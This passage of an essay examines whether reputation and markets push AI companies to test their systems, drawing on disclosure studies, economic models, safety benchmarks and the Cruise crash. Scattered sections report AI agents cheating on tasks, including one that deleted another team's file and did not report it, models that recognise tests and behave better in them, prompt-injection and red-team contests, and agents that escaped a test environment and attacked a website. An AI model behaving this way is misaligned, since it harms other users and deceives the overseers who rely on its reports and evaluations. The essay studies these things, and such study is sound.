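For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made suitable filings both before and after the incident. The researchers checked whether those filings mentioned the incident's type of risk. The company disclosed that type of risk both before and after the incident in 845 cases, only after it in 99, and only before it in seven. In the other 950 cases, half of the total, the company did not disclose it at either time.

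Disclosure depended heavily on the kind of harm. Companies disclosed the relevant risk type for 67 per cent of *system failures*, in which a system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack, but for only 2 per cent of *social system harms*, which damage public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. For example, in November 2024 Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet had already warned of harmful content in its filings. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, and no risk in the filings matched that harm.

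Companies failed to disclose the risk type of 68 per cent of incidents in 2022, compared with 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. For incidents in which AI demeaned or discriminated against a social group, the undisclosed share fell from 85 per cent before 2024 to 3 per cent since. For social system harms, it fell only from 99 per cent to 96 per cent.

Companies' own failures explain little of the improvement. The researchers counted 972 cases in which a company began to disclose a type of risk, and only 6 per cent came within a year of a similar incident at that company. Most companies added these risks at about the same time, after ChatGPT's release. New laws arrived in the same period, and the data cannot separate their effects from those of the technology. Only 1 per cent of incidents led to a revised disclosure that named the product, technology or harm involved, and companies themselves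 reported fewer than 2 per cent of incidents.

### How robust the result is

A company that discloses many types of risk will match some incidents by chance. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year, 1,000 times. By chance alone, companies would have disclosed 54 per cent of system failures and 29 per cent of social system harms in advance. They actually disclosed 62 per cent and 1 per cent, so chance cannot explain why they disclosed so few social system harms.

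The gap was 52 percentage points among the 13 companies with both kinds of incident, compared with 61 overall, so most of it probably didn't arise because careful companies happened to have more system failures. Dating the incidents differently or adding the suppliers of the underlying models also made little difference to the gap.

The choice of categories matters more. With seven broad categories instead of 24 narrow ones, the share of undisclosed social system harms falls from 98 to 58 per cent, while the share for system failures stays at 33 per cent. Allmendinger and colleagues object that broad categories hide real differences, since a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would then count as a warning about damage to public information in general. The objection is reasonable, but the near-total absence of social system harms from disclosures still partly reflects how finely the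 researchers divided the risks, although these harms go undisclosed more often than system failures with either set of categories.

The narrow categories are also lenient because they count general remarks as disclosures. In a sample of 94 incidents that counted as disclosed, 89 matched a passage describing the kind of harm that had occurred, but almost half of those passages were general remarks. Microsoft, for example, warned that "AI algorithms may be flawed", which a company can say without having tested anything.

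### Whether someone can make the company pay

Allmendinger and colleagues infer that companies disclose a harm when somebody can penalize them for it. People who suffer discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain to a regulator, sue or stop using the service. Over the whole period, companies disclosed the relevant risk in fewer than half of the cases of these harms, but far more often than for social system harms, which are spread so thinly across the public that hardly anyone has a claim against the company.

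Disclosures about fraud fit this explanation. Companies did not disclose the risk type in 42 per cent of incidents involving AI scams, though such scams might seem an obvious risk to the company whose system the criminals use. The victims bear most of the loss, and American law largely shields online platforms from liability for what other people post on them. The wording of the filings also fits, since the relevant passages for 245 of 383 disclosed incidents involving unsafe or failing systems named only the company as the party that would suffer.

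Some of the largest companies fit this pattern less well. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72, although some of these incidents injured workers or harmed the companies' own users. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that one incident is too small to matter to investors in a company of that size. Their explanation implies that a company can escape the pressure to prevent a harm because it is large, even when the victims are its customers. It also agrees with Song and colleagues' finding that share-price losses were smaller at large firms.

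The study covered only what companies disclosed, and had no data on what the incidents cost them or how much testing they did. A company may leave out a harm that will cost it a lot, or test carefully for one that it never mentions to investors. The filings therefore support the inference about private losses but do not prove it, and they are even weaker evidence about testing. The sample also left out companies that did not file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

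Anthropic was also missing because it published its first such filing only in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). In it, Anthropic tells investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. Even human extinction can be financially material because it would lower the share price, but the price cannot fall below zero, so investors' losses are limited however great the harm to other people.

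### Harms larger than the company

The limit on what a company can lose matters most in a catastrophe. Suppose an AI company is worth $100 billion, and one of its models has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion for the world but only $100 million for the company's shareholders. Tests that would halve the chance of disaster are worth $5 billion to the world and $50 million to the company. If the tests cost $60 million, a company that seeks only profit will not run them.

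The company also has no financial reason to make the disaster smaller. If the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and better containment would reduce the damage from $10 trillion to $1 trillion, the expected benefit to the world is $9 billion. The company gains nothing, because it would be bankrupt either way.

Economists have noticed an opposing effect, which encourages testing. A company that would lose everything in a disaster would also lose any money it had saved by skipping tests, so testing effectively costs it slightly less than the listed price. Trout points out that this hardly matters when the disaster is unlikely. If the chance is one in a thousand, the effective cost of the $60 million tests falls by only $60,000.

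The cap is now much higher for the most valuable AI companies. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic could therefore bear up to 17.5 per cent of a $10 trillion loss, compared with 1 per cent for the company in the example. But a company's market value is largely the profits investors expect in future, and a disaster would destroy many of those. Shareholders could lose all $1.75 trillion while the victims received only a small part of it.

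The cap may no longer limit what a company pays for smaller disasters. In 2025, Trout judged that the technology giants could survive paying $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that insurers could cover, but that many AI start-ups could not. He valued Anthropic at about $60 billion at the time. It has since accumulated $131 billion in cash, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and could pay $20 billion several times over.

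Trout thinks the race for market share distorts AI companies' incentives more than bankruptcy does, a conclusion that surprised him. He suspects that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. If he is right, making AI companies richer will not by itself make them much more careful.

If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to pay damages to. An anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, notes that developers could earn trillions of dollars from AI that automates the economy, but would not be held liable if it led to human extinction. The people who run these companies would die too, which gives them a strong personal reason to be careful, apart from profit. But each of them would still weigh their own life and fortune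 against the possible gains, and everyone else would bear nearly all of the loss.

### Disasters without a precedent

Reputation also works poorly when the harm is both enormous and rare, because it depends on past conduct and an AI disaster on this scale has never happened. Suppose a careful company has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster each year and a careless one has a one-in-a-hundred chance. After ten years, the careful company has about a 99 per cent chance of a clean record and the careless one has about a 90 per cent chance. A customer who compares two clean records learns almost nothing about which company is more careful. If the careless company does cause a disaster, its reputation will reflect its carelessness only afterwards, too late to have influenced the testing it did before.

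Trout contrasts rare disasters with hallucinations, which happen constantly and which customers hate. A company that eliminated hallucinations would gain a large advantage over its rivals, but work on preventing a rare disaster brings no such reward. A start-up also has to show its investors fast growth, and Trout thinks its managers will usually worry more about falling behind this year than about an accident that may never happen.

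Trout cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer chose the strongest answer, "much more", when the question included biased AI decisions as an example of safety research. He takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected, but the evidence is modest because the survey recorded experts' opinions about priorities and a small change in wording produced the difference.

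The lack of precedent also affects companies' own judgement. A developer that underestimates how often its chatbot makes things up will soon find out from complaints, but one that underestimates the chance of a catastrophe may get no correction for years, and it will release its models sooner than more worried rivals. Trout compares this to the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

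### When one disaster hurts the whole industry

One reply is that AI companies share a reputation. After a catastrophe at one company, the public might turn against all of them and governments might restrict the whole industry. Ortutay reports that Anthropic warns investors in its filing that a serious safety incident involving any company's advanced AI could hurt Anthropic's business, even if its own models did not cause the harm. A shared reputation would give each company a reason to care about its rivals' testing as well as its own.

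An accident at one company can harm its whole industry, as has happened in nuclear power. Trout describes how the accidents at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011 damaged the nuclear industry in each country. After Fukushima, Japan shut down nearly all of its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had nothing to do with the accident. The two accidents, along with Chernobyl in 1986, also strengthened anti-nuclear movements in countries such as Germany and Switzerland.

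But even when a disaster at one company hurts the others, each company still has a reason to free-ride, meaning to benefit from other companies' care without paying for its own. Suppose five AI companies are each worth $100 billion. A disaster at any one of them would destroy that company and cost each of the other four $50 billion, for a total loss of $300 billion. For $150 million, each company can buy extra tests that cut its own chance of causing a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The tests save the company that runs them an expected $100 million, which is less than they cost, and save its four rivals an expected $50 million each.

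If all five companies run the tests, each pays $150 million and avoids $300 million in expected losses. Yet each is $50 million better off skipping its own tests, whatever the others do, so none will run them unless something binds them to. A binding agreement would solve that problem, but the companies would still consider only the industry's own losses. If the disaster cost the world $10 trillion, each company's tests would be worth $10 billion to the world, and the companies together would pay no more than $300 million for them.

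Anthropic's filing contains an example of a company waiting for others to act. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and read the filing closely, says that Anthropic will bring in embedded outside evaluators on its own but will not slow its development of the most advanced models unless the rest of the industry does too.

Good intentions would not remove the problem either. Suppose five companies all want what is best for the world, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe. If their errors are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will release such a model. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and adding more companies raises the chance further.

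American nuclear operators police one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades their operators. Operators must belong to it to get cover from the industry's mutual insurer, and inspection results affect what each one pays. Trout considers the institute an unusually effective case of self-regulation. However, operators created it only after the Three Mile Island accident, and it relies partly on a federal regulator that can take away a plant's licence. Trout sees the beginnings of something similar in the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, but thinks it has a very long way to go.

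## Whether buyers can tell a well-tested system from a poorly tested one

The third premise is that buyers find out which suppliers tested well, soon enough and often enough for careless suppliers to fear losing sales. A business choosing an AI model sees a price, a demonstration and the supplier's own account of its tests. Unlike an inspector at a nuclear plant, who can watch the operators at work, it does not see the testing itself.

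### The market for lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how trade can break down when buyers can't judge quality. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a lemon but the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price reflects the average car and is too low for good ones, so some of their owners don't sell. The average car on the market then gets worse, and buyers offer even less. In the extreme case nobody trades, even though many buyers would have paid a fair price for a good car.

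Suppose half the suppliers of an AI system test it thoroughly. The well-tested version costs $80 per customer to supply and is worth $100 to the customer. The poorly tested version costs $30 and is worth $40. Customers who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, $70. The careful suppliers would lose $10 on each sale, so they would leave, and the price would fall to $40 or less. They could stay only if they made up at least two-thirds of the market, because the average value would then reach $80.

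Akerlof's car owners can't change the quality of their cars, but an AI company chooses how much to test. Even in a market full of careful suppliers, each could save $50 per customer by skipping the tests and still charge the same price. Akerlof's remedies include guarantees, licences and brand names. The claim that competition makes companies test more relies on brand names, which work only if buyers eventually learn the quality of what they bought.

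### What buyers learn from using AI

Phillip Nelson introduced experience goods to economics in 1970. Three years later, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added *credence goods*, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. In one of their examples, a patient whose appendix is removed recovers in the same way whether or not it was diseased, and so never learns whether the surgeon's advice was good.

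An AI system is partly an experience good, whose quality buyers learn by using it, and partly a credence good, whose quality they can't easily judge even after use. Users usually notice wrong answers in daily work if they can check them. A programmer whose assistant writes code that doesn't run finds out within seconds, and a firm whose staff keep correcting the same tool can cancel it. A lawyer can look up a court case that a chatbot has invented, but someone who follows its slightly wrong advice about diet may never connect it with how they feel a year later.

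Rare failures are harder to judge, because most buyers never see one. If a failure has probability *f* on each run of the system, a buyer who runs it *n* times has a *1 − (1 − f)ⁿ* chance of seeing at least one.

| How often the system fails | Chance of a failure in 50 uses | Chance of a failure in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 92% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
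| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.1% |

A month's trial will expose a system that is wrong one time in twenty, but it gives a buyer almost no evidence about whether a system destroys a customer's records one time in 10,000. Buyers can learn more by pooling what they know, as Klein and Leffler assumed they would. If a million customers each use a system once a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about once a day. But other buyers hear about it only if the affected customer recognises the failure, knows which system caused it and tells people.

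Buyers may not notice bias in an AI system even when it is common. Suppose a hiring tool passes 50 per cent of men and 45 per cent of equally qualified women. No single decision looks wrong, and rejected applicants see only their own results. An employer would need to compare about 1,560 men with as many women to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards.

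Whether a model helps attackers is the clearest example of a credence quality, one that buyers can't judge even after using the product. An accountancy firm that uses a model for spreadsheets doesn't find out from this whether the same model would help someone break into a hospital's network.

In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to run $10 million of tests, the tests were worth their cost only if buyers would notice more than half the time that the company had skipped them. Buyers can plausibly notice that often through reputation when the tests are for everyday errors. For the other qualities, customers would notice far less often from their own experience, so someone else has to check.

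### What buyers can consult

The most direct comparison now available is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run them on new models and publish the results. The tracker has 17 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) on topics such as how easily a user can talk a model into helping with chemical weapons. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

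*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

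Across 20 models, the share of runs in which the model cheated ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 per cent, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9 per cent. No buyer could have guessed differences of this size from the suppliers' advertising. Smaller differences mean less because of the margin of error, which for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. A buyer can safely prefer Opus 5.5 to Grok on this measure but should not make much of the gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra.

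The tracker is also better at finding common failures than rare ones. To be 95 per cent sure that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. Gray Swan gets closer to this scale with public contests, in which people compete for prizes by trying to make models misbehave. In a contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8 per cent of the attempts succeeded.

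Other comparisons look at what companies disclose or promise. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. The researchers are from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, and developers do not pay to be included. The average score was 40 out of 100, with IBM at 95 and both xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney at 14. A high score means that a company discloses a lot about its model, and a company could in principle earn one by publishing the results of poor tests. Seven of the developers submitted their own reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Anthropic did not, so the researchers compiled its report.

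The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict controls on AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, ranging from published test results to protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. The institute pays for the index itself, largely from a gift by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It therefore doesn't need to please AI companies, but harsh grades help its campaign for strict controls.

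*AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026) reports, from the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, that documented AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Developers still published few results on responsible-AI benchmarks compared with results on capability. The Index collects other people's figures, and earlier editions named Google and OpenAI among its supporters. Wray's firm advises clients on AI governance and so benefits from alarm about AI, but the contrast between safety and capability reporting is easy to see in almost any product launch. If buyers strongly rewarded good safety scores, at least the best scorers would probably publish them.

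Some of the missing information exists but stays private. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which followed 13 organisations, says that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly concern disclosures that are not made public. Customers comparing two suppliers cannot use these disclosures, although regulators can.

### What a safety score measures

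A published score helps buyers only if it measures safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether well-known safety benchmarks do. They first combined each model's results on ordinary ability tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score, using the weighted average that best captured the differences between dozens of language models. Then they checked how closely the models' results on the safety benchmarks followed that score.

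Scores on many safety tests closely followed models' general capability. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with general capability, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of models were identical. A developer could therefore improve its "safety" score on such a test just by building a bigger model, and advertise the result. Researchers call this safetywashing. Other tests did not have this problem, and on at least one, a test of dangerous knowledge, more capable models did worse because they know more about making weapons.

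A benchmark whose scores rise with capability gives buyers no information beyond the capability scores that every developer already publishes, and it doesn't show which developers spent money on testing. Such a benchmark still has some value, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users whatever caused the improvement. But because of the correlation, the market would have produced most of that improvement anyway.

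Gray Swan's results look less vulnerable to this criticism, because the models rank differently on different tests. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, but they trailed the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models on cheating. A single underlying ability would not produce that pattern. Capability may still explain part of the results, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheated far less than the older Claude Opus 5, at 14.1 per cent.

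Later research found more problems with benchmarks. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks and found that only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models. Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell a test from real use. The best model scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that can recognise a test may behave better in it than it will for the customer. Car buyers learned of a similar problem in 2015, when Volkswagen's diesel engines were found to have software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

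Noise in a grade also weakens the incentive more than one might expect. In the lemons example, careful testing costs an extra $50 per customer. Suppose buyers take a published grade at face value, paying $100 for a system with a good grade and $40 for one with a bad grade, and that the grade is correct with probability *a*. The careful supplier then expects to earn

*(2a − 1) × $60*

more than the careless one. If the grade is right 80 per cent of the time, that is $36, and testing doesn't pay. It pays only when the grade is right more than about 92 per cent of the time.

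### Do published grades change conduct?

The best-known evidence that buyers respond to visible quality grades comes from restaurants. In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a hygiene grade to put in the window. An inspection score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Cities in the county made display compulsory at different times, and Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used those differences to estimate the grades' effects. Where display was compulsory, inspection scores rose by about 5 per cent, and revenue rose by nearly 6 per cent at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1 per cent at those with a C.

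Scores could also have risen because inspectors became more generous once grades mattered to owners. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness, which don't depend on inspectors' judgement, and found a fall of about 20 per cent. That result made the study famous, but it has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the grades were introduced, and that illness then also fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The study is still good evidence that customers respond to a simple grade and that scores improve, but it is much less certain that kitchens became safer.

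The evidence from mining is clearer. Since 2010, American law has required publicly traded mining companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The government was already publishing the same records on a website, so the law changed only where they appeared. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to comply with mines whose owners did not. In the affected mines, safety citations fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent relative to the others, and productivity fell by just under 1 per cent. Investors seem to have noticed the records only once they were in the financial reports, and may have pushed owners to improve safety.

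Here too, publicity protected people who were not customers, in this case miners. But a mine's filing must include counts of violations and deaths. The filings in which AI companies warn that algorithms may be flawed contain nothing an investor could compare.

An early case in AI is the audit that Buolamwini and Gebru published in 2018. They tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from African and European countries. The programs made few mistakes on light-skinned men but many on dark-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test some months later for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies.

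| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not included | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not included | 22.5% |

All five companies sold to similar customers and had the same commercial reasons to be accurate. The three that the auditors had named did much better on the second test than the other two, Amazon and Kairos. This suggests that competition had done little to improve this hidden quality until somebody measured it publicly. However, nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in the first audit, and the named companies knew which kinds of face the auditors would look at. Even so, a small academic team with about a thousand photographs got three large companies to fix a problem that their customers had hardly noticed.

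The Foundation Model Transparency Index has had a less steady effect. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that the average score rose from 37 in October 2023, when the project began, to 58 six months later, when developers submitted their own reports. The average fell to 40 in 2025, partly because the index itself changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including the two that came last. Still, openness had not become the norm after two years of public scoring.

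### When testers compete for customers

All of these grades came from governments or academics, who did not depend on the companies for income, but many other testers do. For example, a company that issues a bond usually pays a rating agency to estimate how likely the company is to repay its debt, and it can switch to another agency if it expects a better rating there.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the credit rating market for decades, until a third agency, Fitch, grew to issue roughly a third of corporate ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries in which Fitch grew at different rates between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch's share had risen most. Their ratings there also matched the interest rates investors demanded less closely and became worse at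 predicting which companies would default. Competition appears to have made the older agencies' famous names less valuable to protect, as a thin profit margin does in Klein and Leffler's model.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) disputed this reading, arguing that Fitch had grown in industries where ratings were high for other reasons. They found no effect of competition once they allowed for that.

Evidence from car inspections agrees with Becker and Milbourn's result and draws on far more data. In New York State, private garages test vehicle emissions, and the state restricts what they may charge, so a garage cannot attract customers by cutting its price. It can attract them by passing their cars, which benefits the drivers but exposes other people to the exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. It found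 that garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that test reports are unreliable because of how testers get their work. Factories there had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution, and the auditors very often reported figures just under the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) stopped a randomly chosen group of factories from choosing their own auditors, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

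### Whether AI evaluators face the same pressure

AI developers choose most of their outside testers and decide when to use them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own association, describes outside assessment as a complement to internal testing that companies can use "where appropriate". A tester that relies on such invitations is more like a New York garage than a Los Angeles hygiene inspector, because it depends on the company it assesses. This is true even if the tester charges nothing, since a developer can withdraw access to its models as easily as it can withdraw a fee.

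Gray Swan's tracker avoids part of the problem because developers do not commission it. Faisal reports that the company funds the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to developers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers them "findings rigorous enough to cite in your model card", the document a developer publishes alongside a model. Gray Swan says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the co-sponsors of an earlier contest with $171,800 in prizes.

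Gray Swan has an even closer tie to OpenAI through Zico Kolter. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* lists him as co-founder and chief scientist, and he also chairs the committee that oversees safety and security at OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's models had the four best results on cheating. Nothing suggests that Gray Swan favoured them. Google's models led on prompt injection, and the worst result on that test went to a model from Nvidia, which is working with Gray Swan on new benchmarks. But the tasks are private, so outsiders cannot rerun them to check for bias. Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" in safety, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), but that would require the lowest-scoring companies to believe the scores too.

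In September 2026, the question of who may test AI became a political fight. Two months earlier, OpenAI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The attack was investigated by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR's spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended, and METR says it takes no money from the leading AI companies.

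Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, describes subtler forms of dependence: many safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, use the companies' models for free, and share a small set of donors who worry about human extinction. Anthropic has suggested METR as a possible outside evaluator, but Anthropic's competitors are unlikely to accept METR. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's plan for outside evaluation will produce meaningful oversight.

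Other critics object to the evaluators' politics. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares them to the researchers who advised social media companies on disinformation, and calls them partisans posing as neutral experts. An evaluator who fears AI too much would overstate its risks, while one who wants to keep a client happy would understate them, and a buyer reading the report can't easily correct for either. AI companies answer that the field is small and that their former employees are the people best able to test these models. That is probably true, which makes the conflict of interest hard to remove.

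Musk proposed that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. A rival has good reason to look hard for faults, but it may go easy in the hope of getting the same treatment in return. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a similar exchange in 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models but found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse. Praising a competitor's model is a reassuring sign of honesty, but one voluntary exchange can't show how developers would review each other if large contracts depended on the outcome.

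No study of AI evaluators yet matches those of rating agencies and garages, so this section relies more on theory. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a market in which companies must hire an auditor and a government pays auditors without knowing which are good. Good auditors catch some of the companies that skip safety work, while poor ones catch none, but good auditors' tools and staff cost more than clients will pay. Companies know which kind of auditor they have before they decide how careful to be.

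In the model, paying auditors for each unsafe company they catch ends up removing their incentive to audit well. Suppose good auditing costs an extra 1 and detects an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, and the reward is 5. If a company is careless whoever audits it, a good auditor expects to earn 3, for a net gain of 2. But a company that expects a good auditor will act safely, so the auditor catches nothing and loses 1. Auditors therefore stop investing in quality, and companies can then stop being careful with less risk of being caught.

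Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor unless evidence emerges that it missed something it should have found. If the payment is 5 and the government discovers half of all such misses, a poor auditor with careless clients expects 2.5, while a good one keeps 4 after its costs. The good auditor earns more because its work deters carelessness. The scheme requires a government that can find failures the auditors overlooked. Its benefits also shrink in the paper's model when the number of AI companies falls from 50 to about 10, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems.

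## Driverless cars, where failures are visible and traceable

The claim that reputation makes AI companies test more should be easiest to support with driverless taxis. Their crashes happen in the street, in front of witnesses, whereas a chatbot can fail in a private conversation. The taxi's cameras also record the crash, and the company can't blame a customer for misusing the car because it owns and operates the car itself.

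In 2023 two companies were carrying passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco. Cruise, in which the carmaker General Motors (GM) held a 79 per cent stake, lost its permit after one serious crash, and GM later stopped funding it. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is still growing and publishes its crash record. Regulators did most of the punishing, although it looks as if the market rewarded the more careful company.

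### The crash and what Cruise said about it

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman at a San Francisco crossing and drove off. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but still hit her. The car's software mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. The car drove about 20 feet with her pinned underneath, causing severe injuries, according to Fortune (2024).

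Most of what is known about the next few hours comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. Cruise published the firm's main findings, and the blogger Dan Luu wrote detailed notes on the full report. The investigators interviewed 88 employees and contractors but no regulators. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM.

Shortly before one in the morning, Cruise issued a press statement that blamed the other driver. Its employees said they didn't know about the dragging at that point. An engineer raised it at 3.45, and more than 100 employees knew by the time Cruise met officials later that morning. At 6.45 the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and his head of communications decided not to correct the statement or give journalists the full video.

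Cruise then briefed the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle safety for the federal government. Its staff played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging, but a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, and the company's written reports to NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash also left it out. The day after the crash, safety and engineering staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road, and Vogt and his chief operating officer said no.

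Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone meant to deceive the regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to officials, and a fixation on correcting the false story that Cruise's car had caused the accident. One vice-president wrote that night that the company was "under siege". Cruise's leaders cared so much about its reputation that they argued over who was at fault when they should have been telling officials what had happened.

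They could not keep the dragging quiet for long, because too many other people knew about it. Firefighters had freed the woman from under the car. City officials saw the full video without technical trouble and asked about it. Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, citing a local politician, and the DMV said another government agency had told it about the dragging.

### Who punished Cruise

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a human driver. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the legal grounds, which included that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver at the wheel, but it chose to stop all its driving nationwide. On 2 November it recalled the driving software in all 950 of its vehicles.

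Nine people left Cruise that December because of how it had handled the crash, and Vogt and two other senior figures had also left by the time the report came out. Cruise created a chief safety officer post, and GM sent in its own managers. At least five state and federal agencies opened investigations or inquiries. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the taxi business, citing the time and money it would take to expand and growing competition among driverless taxis.

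Passengers had little chance to punish Cruise. They could boycott its driverless rides only in the three weeks between the crash and the suspension, and for the first few days they had only Cruise's version of events. Passengers might not have left in large numbers anyway, since the victim was a pedestrian and the crash gave them little reason to fear for their own safety.

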